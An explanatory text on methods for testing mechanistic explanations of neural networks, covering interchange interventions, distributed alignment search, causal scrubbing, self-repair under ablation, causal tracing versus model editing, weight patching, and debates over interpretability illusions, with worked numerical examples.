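*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with a network that adds three digits, a, b and c. Suppose the network first computes S = a + b, stores S in a group of neurons L, and then adds c.

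On the input (1, 2, 3), the algorithm and the network both output 6, but so would any other correct method of adding. To test the intermediate step, we take (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 6) as the source input. In the algorithm, we replace the base input's S (3) with the source input's S (9), so the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12. In the network, we replace the base run's activations at L with the source run's (an interchange intervention). If the hypothesis is right, the network must output 12. If it outputs 15, L carries the complete sum. If it still outputs 6, nothing that differs at L between the two inputs affects the output.

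An answer of 12 is encouraging but not conclusive. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 larger than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so replacing any two of them gives 12. The source input (5, 3, 9) separates all the possibilities:

| What L contributes to the answer | Answer with source (4, 5, 6) | Answer with source (5, 3, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 10 |
| b | 9 | 7 |
| c | 9 | 12 |
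| a + b | 12 | 11 |
| a + c | 12 | 16 |
| b + c | 12 | 13 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 17 |

Digits from 0 to 9 allow 1,000 inputs and therefore a million pairs of base and source. The hypothesis requires a match on every pair. More generally, an algorithm is a constructive causal abstraction of a network under these conditions:

- Each variable in the algorithm corresponds to its own group of neurons. The groups don't overlap, and some neurons may belong to none.
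- A fixed rule translates the activations of each group into a value of its variable.
- Changing a group's activations has the same effects, after translation, as changing its variable to the corresponding value.

In the example, we would therefore also need to find a group for c and test it the same way. The groups matter because agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions may not show where the network represents each variable, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out.

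If swapping L always gives the source's a + b plus the base's c, the network doesn't use any trace of c that a probe might find in L.

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm on every pair, so researchers usually report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = (swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer) / (all swaps)

If the network's answer matches the explanation's prediction in 870 of 1,000 swaps, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 0.87. A single mismatch refutes the claim that the explanation is exact, but researchers have not agreed on a score below which an approximate explanation fails. The choice of pairs also affects the score. If a variable has two equally common values, about half of all random pairs leave it unchanged, so even a location that the network ignores can score about 0.5.

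Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences combined words such as "every", "no" and "not" in complicated ways. A BERT model reached 88% accuracy and partly matched the tree-shaped algorithm that had generated the correct labels. An LSTM, an older type of network, reached 46% accuracy and showed no such match.

### Learning which directions hold a variable

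So far, each variable has had its own neurons. Suppose instead that a layer of two neurons represents a + b along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and c along (0.8, −0.6), and that later layers read off the two values and add them. The base input (1, 2, 3) then gives the vector (4.2, 0.6), and the source input (4, 5, 6) gives (10.2, 3.6).

| What we copy from the source | New vector | Reading of a + b | Reading of c | Answer |
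|---|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron | (10.2, 0.6) | 6.6 | 7.8 | 14.4 |
| Second neuron | (4.2, 3.6) | 5.4 | 1.2 | 6.6 |
| Both neurons | (10.2, 3.6) | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Only the part along (0.6, 0.8) | (7.8, 5.4) | 9 | 3 | 12 |

No swap of whole neurons gives 12, although the layer represents exactly the variable we want. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, learns the right directions. If h is the base vector, s is the source vector and w is a direction of length 1, the swap produces

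h + (w · s − w · h)w.

To swap several perpendicular directions, we add one such term for each. Training keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the directions by gradient descent so that the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's as often as possible. Researchers then calculate the IIA on pairs they held back from training. They normally choose the number of directions by hand, but Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the number too.

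A low score after training counts against the hypothesis that this layer holds the variable in that many directions. The network might hold it elsewhere or in a non-linear form, or training might have missed the right directions. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports low scores from a search for the carried 1 in four-digit addition in two versions of a language model. On new problems, the best swaps produced the exact answer the algorithm required only 1.6% of the time in one version and 12.5% in the other. Scores were about as low on the problems used to choose the swaps, so overfitting doesn't explain the failure.

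DAS can also give a perfect score to a hypothesis with almost no content. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers between 1 and 10 without errors, then applied DAS at every layer. They could locate each number separately up to layer 4, but only the complete sum at layer 11. Between those layers, the hypothesis that the model adds the first two numbers first was the most accurate of the three possible orders, but only partly accurate.

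However, a trivial algorithm whose only variable is the complete sum scored perfectly at every layer, including those where the numbers were still separate. This score shows only that the 256 swapped directions carried all the input information that mattered for the answer. Pîslar and colleagues therefore allow the algorithm to vary from input to input, and measure both an explanation's accuracy and how many inputs it covers.

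A variable that passes the test may also have parts. Suppose L stores a and b separately, and later layers add them. Swapping all of L then gives the right answer for every pair, just as if L stored the sum. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to test smaller pieces of L, for example by looking for a piece that changes only a when swapped. In the original DAS experiments, a variable for how the meanings of two words were related broke down into representations of the individual words, while a variable for whether two objects were equal did not break down into representations of the objects.

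### Replacing everything that shouldn't matter

An interchange intervention usually tests whether the network's output changes as the hypothesis predicts. Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests whether the network still performs well when researchers replace every activation the hypothesis allows them to replace.

The hypothesis might be that L holds a + b, another group M holds c, and no other neurons in the layer matter. With the base input (1, 2, 3), we can then replace the activations of L with those from any input whose first two numbers add up to 3, such as (0, 3, 8). We can replace the activations of M with those from any input that ends in 3, such as (9, 4, 3). The other neurons' activations can come from a random input. If the hypothesis is right, the network still outputs 6. If L instead holds a + b + c and M has no effect, the network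 outputs 11 when L's activations come from (0, 3, 8).

The full procedure works backwards through the network, choosing new inputs at each step, and repeats the process over a whole dataset. A clear drop in average performance refutes the hypothesis, because at least one difference it treats as irrelevant must matter. A small drop is weaker evidence in its favour, since gains on some inputs can hide losses on others. A vague hypothesis is also hard to refute because it permits few replacements. A hypothesis that every detail of the input matters everywhere permits none, so the test can't refute it.

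### Several explanations can pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, argue that passing the field's tests does not single out one explanation. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Two explanations of the same behaviour conflict if they attribute different algorithms to the network, or place the same algorithm in different parts of it.
2. Conflicting explanations can all pass the tests perfectly.
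3. Therefore, a perfect result doesn't show that an explanation is the right one.

To support the second premise, they trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a".

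Méloux and colleagues tried every way of deleting parts of this network and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for consistent ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logical operations and found an average of 535.8 per circuit. A single neuron can have several interpretations, depending on which activations the researcher counts as "true". For example, a neuron whose activation is a + b can take the values 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR if both 1 and 2 count as true, and an AND if only 2 does.

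They also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that matched them with an IIA of 1. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

Larger networks made the problem worse. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect matches between algorithms and neurons from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four operations. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

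These totals somewhat overstate the disagreement. If a network holds the same value in two places, two explanations that locate it differently may both be true. XOR also has only four inputs, apart from random noise, so there are only 16 pairs of base and source on which a wrong algorithm could fail. Still, the network matched two different algorithms perfectly. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may not have the same problem, but they reasonably ask to be shown why it would disappear.

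One response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation, and in their experiments, choosing the simplest still left more than one. Another response is to accept any explanation that lets us predict and control a model, much as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. This works only if the explanations also agree about cases we have not tested.

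### With a flexible enough map, almost anything passes

DAS relies on an alignment map, a reversible function that expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates so that researchers can swap some of them. Its usual map is a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved a theorem with five premises:

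- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Therefore, for any algorithm that solves the task, some alignment map matches it perfectly to the network. The map itself can identify the input from the activations, calculate the algorithm's variable, and produce new activations that make the network give the required answer, so a perfect match would reveal very little about the network.

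The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained non-linear maps on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using the indirect object identification task. The algorithm they tested has one variable, the order in which the two names appear. The non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. In the largest model, linear maps reached a near-perfect IIA only at the end of the model's training, and their IIA rose roughly as the model got better at the task.

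Non-linear maps also removed differences between layers. In a small network that compared pairs of objects, linear maps found the relevant variables much less accurately in the third layer than in earlier ones, but non-linear maps scored nearly perfectly in all three. The choice of map can therefore determine where a variable seems to be. One algorithm, which only kept a copy of the first object, stayed near 50% with every map, probably because the maps were too small to match it.

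### Limiting the maps and testing new cases

The obvious reply, allowing only linear maps, assumes that networks represent the relevant variables linearly, which is part of what researchers want to find out. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) knew of no pretrained large language model with a causal variable in non-linear form, but they cite small recurrent networks with non-linear representations.

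Linear maps can also find false variables. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) looked for the carried 1 in two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B. A successful swap replaces the carry in 27 + 64, which is 1, with the carry from 18 + 11, which is 0, and changes the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations failed to align the model with this variable, but a slightly more flexible linear map succeeded.

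However, deleting the two dimensions the map had found lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The map seems to have linked a direction that reflects the carry to an unrelated direction that changes the answer. Backup components might explain why the deletion did so little harm, but the result is still strong evidence that the model doesn't normally use these dimensions to carry. The researchers also proved that rotations can produce false variables, though under stricter conditions.

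Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that, on a minimal definition, almost any network implements almost any algorithm, but they argue that a good explanation should also predict behaviour in cases that researchers did not use to find it. For example, if a child compares a pair of shapes with a pair of faces by checking whether the two items in each pair match, the same method should still work when arrows replace the faces.

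Non-linear maps can fail this kind of test. In the 2025 study by Sutter and colleagues, they had a low IIA when the training and test names were different. But holding back examples of the same kind isn't enough, because the experiments that produced the perfect scores on untrained models and the false carry variable also used held-back examples. A failure on new cases is also ambiguous, because the network might use a different method for them.

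Hu and colleagues recommend designing interventions for which competing explanations predict different results. Researchers should state what operation a component performs and predict which later quantities a change to it will and won't affect. This advice is general and includes no fixed standard for passing, but an experiment in mice illustrates it well. While a mouse waits to make a planned movement, both hemispheres of its brain show preparatory activity. Each hemisphere might maintain this activity independently, or they might support each other. When researchers briefly silenced one hemisphere, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover by the end of the wait. This suggests that either hemisphere can maintain the plan and help restore it in the other.

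The deletion experiment on Llama has the same logic. A real carry variable and a false one could both explain the successful swaps, but deleting a real one should have damaged the model's addition unless a backup took over.

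## How can patching results mislead?

Patching results can lead to wrong conclusions even when the measurements are accurate. Language models often have backup components that take over when an important component is patched, which can make that component look dispensable. Patching can also trigger behaviour that the model never shows on its own, or point to a component that only passes on what another has computed.

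### Self-repair

Later components often make up for part of what an ablation removes, which researchers call self-repair.

GPT-2 small's circuit for choosing between two names is a clear example. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated the three name mover heads, and the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

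To measure self-repair, researchers start with a head's direct effect, the amount its output adds to the correct token's logit if no later component responds to it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2 because self-repair makes up the other 0.3.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. For layers in the middle of the model, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this came from a later attention layer that increased its contribution. The rest came from late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the model's top answer and now lowered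 it less. At layer 23 of 32, where the relationship was strongest, the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' response to losing it.

It is puzzling that training would produce this, because nobody removes layers when a model is in normal use. Wang and colleagues had suspected dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. But Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so the effect must have another cause in that model. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training might occasionally break components by accident and so reward robustness.

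Rushing and Nanda found that some self-repair happens without any other component changing its output. Just before a transformer computes its logits, a step called LayerNorm divides the final vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions to the logits grow. If the correct token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the rescaling enlarges the rest by 2%, then the new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a drop of 0.31 instead of 0.5. They estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they present the figure as a rough indication.

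Another cause of self-repair is anti-erasure. Suppose an early head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons can have a large effect. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the most important neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons responsible vary from prompt to prompt. Attention heads can have the same effect. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the name circuit to the two negative name movers, which lower the scores of names, and finds that the backup heads work by a different mechanism.

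### Does anything switch on?

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is too noisy to have a single explanation. Its size varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have a single explanation, which is that the later components respond to the ablated signal in the same way before and after the ablation.

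To test this, they changed the signal gradually instead of deleting it. They studied models judging whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the verdict. On their scale, λ = 1 is the signal's normal value, λ = −1 is its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and λ = 0 is halfway between. They found that a later unit's contribution to the correct answer roughly follows a straight line:

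contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal, and γ is a fixed slope. If own is 1 and γ is −1.5, the unit contributes −0.5 in the normal run and 1 when λ = 0. It looks like a backup that has just switched on, although it follows the same rule in both runs.

Across four models, 68 of the 81 later units had a reliably nonzero slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at values in between with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. A backup that stayed inactive until the signal disappeared would not produce such a line. In the GPT-2 small circuit, seven of the ten testable heads also followed this pattern, all with negative slopes.

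This makes self-repair less mysterious, because it requires no special defence against damage. But apart from the name circuit, the evidence comes from a single task and from units chosen because they promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false". How much each cause contributes also seems to depend on the experiment. LayerNorm explained at most 4.5% of the response that Ahmad and colleagues checked. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that when ten heads in GPT-2 XL were ablated, backup responses supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair. It also reports repair in a smaller model when the researchers rounded the heads' weights to 4 bits. Rounding damages heads without switching them off, so self-repair is not just a side effect of deleting components.

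### Finding the backups

A perfectly dormant backup head has no effect when ablated in the intact model, so methods that examine heads one at a time in that model cannot distinguish it from an irrelevant head. To find such backups, Gong and colleagues ablate each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main components, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows.

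In GPT-2 small, this method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure fell to about 40% when other sets of three heads that did similar damage were removed, so the method was detecting more than a general reaction to damage. Holding the eight top-ranked heads at their original outputs while removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, which shows that changes in those heads caused much of the repair.

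Researchers must supply the main components before using the method, and it has worked best on the circuit where they already knew the backups. Its ranking agreed with measured repair in eleven of twelve tests across four kinds of mechanism, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

Rushing and Nanda point out that a circuit search only requires deciding whether each component belongs in the circuit, and that important components usually have much larger effects than the rest. Partial self-repair will therefore leave most of these decisions unchanged. It matters more for borderline components and for claims about exactly how much a component contributes.

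### Activations that never occur together

A patch can create a combination of activations that no input produces. Suppose heads A and B both output 1 on the Eiffel Tower prompt and 0 on the Colosseum prompt. A later neuron computes ReLU(A − B) and adds the result to the score of "Paris". The neuron outputs 0 on both prompts. If we copy A's output from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run, A − B becomes 1 and the neuron raises the score of "Paris". The result seems to confirm that A promotes "Paris", but the effect comes from a neuron that is inactive in both unpatched runs.

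Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that such combinations are hard to avoid. Suppose a layer's natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. They prove that, given enough pairs, swapping coordinates eventually produces activations outside the natural range unless that range is a box aligned with the coordinate axes, meaning that each coordinate can take any of its values whatever the others are. The outputs of different heads are unlikely to be this independent, so patching whole heads should cause the same problem.

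They also measured the problem in real models for three methods, including sparse autoencoders and a version of distributed alignment search. In each case, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two samples of natural activations were from each other. None of the three methods replaced whole heads, so we don't know how large the effect is for ordinary patching.

A patch that creates an unnatural activation still gives the right result if whatever is unusual about the activation doesn't affect later layers. But it can also cause errors that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which an intervention produced the expected answer in one context and an unrelated answer in another. Nobody can test every context, so a successful patch on one set of prompts can't rule out errors on others.

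Researchers can reduce the risk by avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length of the residual stream vector most, or by holding LayerNorm's scaling factor at its original value. Grant and colleagues also recommend checking whether a patch activates units that stay off on natural inputs, which would expose the neuron in the example with heads A and B. For learned directions, they added a training penalty that keeps altered activations close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty made the activations more natural without lowering the interchange intervention accuracy. They acknowledge that this makes hidden routes less likely but doesn't eliminate them.

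### Where a fact is and where to change it

In 2022, Meng and colleagues relied on the idea that if patching shows where a model stores a fact, that should be the best place to change it. Their method, causal tracing, is activation patching that uses noise to corrupt the input. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", adding noise to the subject's tokens lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

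On average, restoring the early and middle MLP layers at the subject's last token did the most to recover the answer, so Meng and colleagues designed ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one MLP layer in that range. ROME works well at making the model give the new answer, which seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found the right place.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether causal tracing identifies the best layer for editing individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and used ROME to replace each with a false statement at several layers. If it does, edits at a layer should work better for facts with strong tracing effects there. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13). At most other layers it was close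 to zero.

The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. These figures are weaker evidence against tracing than they seem, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the results were similar with three other ways of changing the weights, and with goals such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these experiments, layer alone explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

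Causal tracing helped most when the task closely resembled it, with an edit that made the model give the correct answer despite noise in the subject. Even then, tracing added only about 3 percentage points.

Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing shows which activations carry the fact when the model runs, while editing shows where a change in the weights can alter the answer. These places can differ because every layer adds to the same residual stream. For example, if layer 5 adds 3 to the score of "Seattle", an edit that makes layer 15 add 6 to the score of "Rome" can change the answer, even if layer 15 played no part in recalling the fact before the edit. The researchers admit that this explanation is incomplete. Later layers depend on the right information from earlier ones, so it is surprising that an edit works at almost any layer.

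Causal tracing could still be right about where the information is, despite this result. It also identified the subject's last token as important, and ROME does work better there on average than at other tokens. But a successful edit is poor evidence that a fact is stored at the edited location, because the edit might have worked just as well elsewhere. Someone who wants to change a model would do better to compare edits at different layers directly.

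### Relays and sources

A component can also have a large patching effect because it passes on something that an earlier component computed. This matters when researchers want to know which weights give a model an ability. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish components that compute something from those that pass it on. They compare a base model with a version trained further to follow instructions, giving both the same prompt. They copy a component's weights, rather than its activation, from the trained model into the base model.

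Suppose an early neuron outputs 0 in the base model and 1 in the trained model. A later head doubles the neuron's output, and training did not change the head's weights. The head then outputs 0 in the base model and 2 in the trained model.

| Component copied into the base model | Output after copying its activation | Output after copying its weights |
|---|---|---|
| Early neuron (source) | 2 | 2 |
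| Later head (relay) | 2 | 0 |

Activation patching gives both components full marks. Weight patching singles out the neuron, because the head's weights have no effect without the neuron's signal.

A single logit can't show whether a model is following an instruction throughout a long answer, so Sun and colleagues looked for a direction in the residual stream that distinguishes prompts with an instruction from the same prompts without it. They scored each patch by how much of the gap between the two models it closed along that direction.

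They tested six instructions, such as writing only in capital letters, on three pairs of Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. They left out other instructions because the directions found for those instructions were too weak.

In the 3-billion-parameter model, activation patching pointed mainly to attention heads in the middle layers for the capital-letters task, while weight patching pointed to neurons in early layers. Ablating a few of those heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of the ability. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. We would expect this if the heads pass on information that the early neurons produce.

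The two sets of components also seem to be connected. Sun and colleagues traced back from the 20 heads that scored highest in activation patching to the neurons that fed into them. On average, weight patching had also identified about half of these neurons for the capital-letters task, and about 35% across all six tasks. The important heads also attended more to the words of the instruction than the same heads did in the base model.

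Weight patching finds where further training changed the model, so it can't locate an ability that the base model already had. A component that scores highly may itself depend on earlier parts that both models share, so it is a source only relative to the base model. Testing every neuron took about 25 hours for the smallest model and 20 days for the largest, while a gradient estimate took less than half a minute. But in the largest model, only about half of the estimate's top 1,000 neurons were also in the exact test's top 1,000.

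### Results that depend on the prompts

Even a sound experiment supports conclusions only about prompts like the ones it used. In another test, Sun and colleagues took the 2,000 early neurons that mattered most for one instruction, restored them in the base model, and measured performance on all six instructions. The neurons usually helped most with the instruction used to select them. The general pattern of early neurons, middle heads and later neurons recurred across tasks, but the specific components often differed. Someone who had studied only the instruction to use capital letters might have wrongly concluded that its neurons were the ones the model used to follow instructions in general.

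The backup heads in GPT-2 small are a similar case. They got their name from the two-name task, but Rushing and Nanda found that on more general text these heads sometimes copy names without any ablation. The researchers therefore suggest that several heads can do the same job, and that the first to do it normally signals to the others that it is done. Consistent with this, the backups began to copy names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. However, heads that perform other basic jobs, such as induction heads, don't seem to have such substitutes. "Backup" describes what the heads do on one kind of sentence, and would be misleading as a description of their function in the model.

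The way researchers select prompts can also affect how common a behaviour appears. Abdelsalam and colleagues, who studied code with misleading names and comments, required each pair of programs to produce a conflict in at least one of their four models. This is reasonable because patching needs a difference to trace. But because of this selection, the large drop in accuracy they found doesn't measure how often misleading comments cause errors in ordinary code.

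Researchers can guard against these mistakes by identifying components with one set of prompts and testing them on another that differs in form as well as content. Changing only the names in the sentence template would not have shown what the backup heads do elsewhere.

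## What happens when the thing changed is a direction rather than a component?

Patching a whole component replaces everything it writes, which may include many features. A more precise experiment changes the activation vector only along one direction. If the features had perpendicular directions, this would change one feature at a time. In superposition the directions overlap, so changing one feature also changes others. Even without superposition, a direction that researchers find by searching for an effect may change the answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

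### Side effects of overlapping directions

In the earlier example, three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. The overlap between any two directions is −½, so adding t times the first direction raises the first feature's reading by t and lowers each of the others by t/2. Suppose only the second feature is active, at strength 1, and we try to switch on the first as well.

| Amount added along the first direction | Readings of the three features | After ReLU |
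|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1.5 | 1, 0.25, −1.25 | 1, 0.25, 0 |
| 2 | 1.5, 0, −1.5 | 1.5, 0, 0 |

When the first feature's reading reaches 1, the second feature has lost three quarters of its strength. If the model's answer then changes, we can't tell whether the increase in the first feature or the decrease in the second caused it.

Removing one feature can also change the reading of another. Suppose again that only the second feature is active. If we delete the part of the vector that lies along the first direction, the second feature's reading falls from 1 to 0.75. An ablation can therefore make an inactive feature look important.

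The same interference occurs in normal use, but superposition works best when features that share dimensions rarely occur together. An intervention that switches on a feature where it wouldn't normally be active can create the combinations that the network handles worst.

Choosing the direction of the change more carefully helps only if the space has enough dimensions. With just two directions 120 degrees apart, we could move the vector at right angles to the second, which would change the first reading and leave the second alone. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) notes that readings free of interference exist whenever the directions are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. A set with more directions than dimensions is never linearly independent. For the three directions in a plane, the readings always sum to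 zero, so raising one by t must lower the other two by t in total.

In a wide layer, each side effect is smaller, but there are many more of them. With 100,000 features in 768 dimensions, a typical overlap is at least about 0.036. Adding 1 along one direction shifts a typical reading by 0.036, which a threshold in a later layer could remove. Adding 20 shifts it by about 0.7, which could make many absent features look present.

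### A direction made of two unrelated halves

A second problem doesn't depend on superposition. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, illustrate it with a network that takes a number x and computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second value plus the third, so the network returns x. The first value varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third carries x to the output.

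Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5.

| What we copy from the source | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First value | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second value | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second values | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third value | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Only the part along (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last row patches along the diagonal between the first two values. The inputs differ by d = 4 in the first value and not at all in the second, so the patch moves both values by d/2 = 2. The second value is now 2, which no input produces, and the output rises by 4. This matches the source's answer exactly, although the network never uses this route.

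This direction would pass two sensible tests. Templeton and colleagues, for instance, asked whether a concept was reliably present when a latent was active, and whether changing the latent had a relevant effect on behaviour. Here the first hidden value is connected to the input and the second affects the output, but in normal use nothing passes between them.

MLP blocks are a likely place for such directions. In GPT-2 small, each block's 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so changes to the neurons' activations along at least 2,304 dimensions cancel out before reaching it.

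### The false direction in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues looked for a real case in the circuit that chooses between two names. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads, which signal the position of the repeated name, and the name movers, which read this signal. In earlier patching experiments, the block had contributed little.

The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions from the effects of swaps, to find one direction in that block's neurons and another in the residual stream just after it. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. The table shows the average share of the logit difference that each patch removed. A value above 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name. Brackets show the share of prompts on which the model then predicted that name.

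| What they patched | MLP block, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| Only its connected part | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| Only its disconnected part | 0% (0%) | 13.9% (0.4%) |
| The whole activation vector | −8% (0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |

In the MLP block, the disconnected part is the part that never reaches the residual stream. Every part of the residual stream is connected to something that follows, so there the researchers used the part that has no effect on the name movers' queries.

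The direction in the stream behaves as a real signal should. Removing its disconnected part makes little difference, and patching the whole stream has a similar effect. The direction in the MLP block loses more than two thirds of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole block slightly increases the model's preference for the right name. The researchers tested both directions on new names, objects and sentence templates, so simple overfitting does not explain the result.

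They also replaced the block's weights with random numbers, repeated the search, and found a direction with an even stronger effect. This is perhaps the most convincing result, because a block with random weights can't have learned to carry the signal.

Makelov and colleagues expect to find false directions in most MLP blocks that lie between two communicating components. The block reads the residual stream, so its activations vary with whatever signal the stream carries. Its output weights can write along any direction in the stream, including the one the later component reads. A search can therefore produce a false direction by combining an activation direction that varies with the signal and another that writes to the direction the later component reads.

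The same mechanism may explain why ROME can edit a fact at almost any layer, which puzzled Hase and colleagues. ROME adds a term to an MLP block's output weights that responds to activations along one direction and adds to the output along another. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues could closely approximate these edits by changing the activations along a single direction. Without the disconnected part of that direction, the change had almost no effect. An edit can therefore produce the new answer through a new pathway, whether or not the block originally stored the fact.

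### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, disagreed with this account in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They pointed out that removing the disconnected part can make even a true direction fail. In the small network, everyone agrees that the third hidden value carries the signal. The connected part of its direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the false diagonal, so the false direction does better than the true one.

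The objection depends on the vector's length, though. Patching normally uses a direction of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling it would make the failure worse, but patching along the rescaled direction gives an output of 5. The false diagonal also gives 5 after rescaling, because its connected part points the same way. Only one direction in this hidden layer affects the output, so the test can't distinguish between directions here. The example is too small to show how well the test works in GPT-2, where the block's output has 768 dimensions.

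Wu and colleagues also argue that the effect in GPT-2 was too small to mislead anyone. The patch changed the prediction on only 4.2% of prompts, which they interpret as a failure to find relevant structure. When they repeated the search, patching changed the prediction on about 4% of prompts for the MLP block and 70% for the stream, and they concluded that the block carries hardly any information about the order of the names. They add that a large percentage fall in the logit difference means little if the model hardly preferred either name before the patch.

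On this task, however, the average logit difference is about 3.5, so removing nearly half of it is a substantial effect. Makelov and colleagues note that three components with effects of this size would be enough to change the prediction. A researcher who required swaps to change most answers would have rejected the false direction, but would also reject real ones, because circuits often have several components that each contribute part of a signal.

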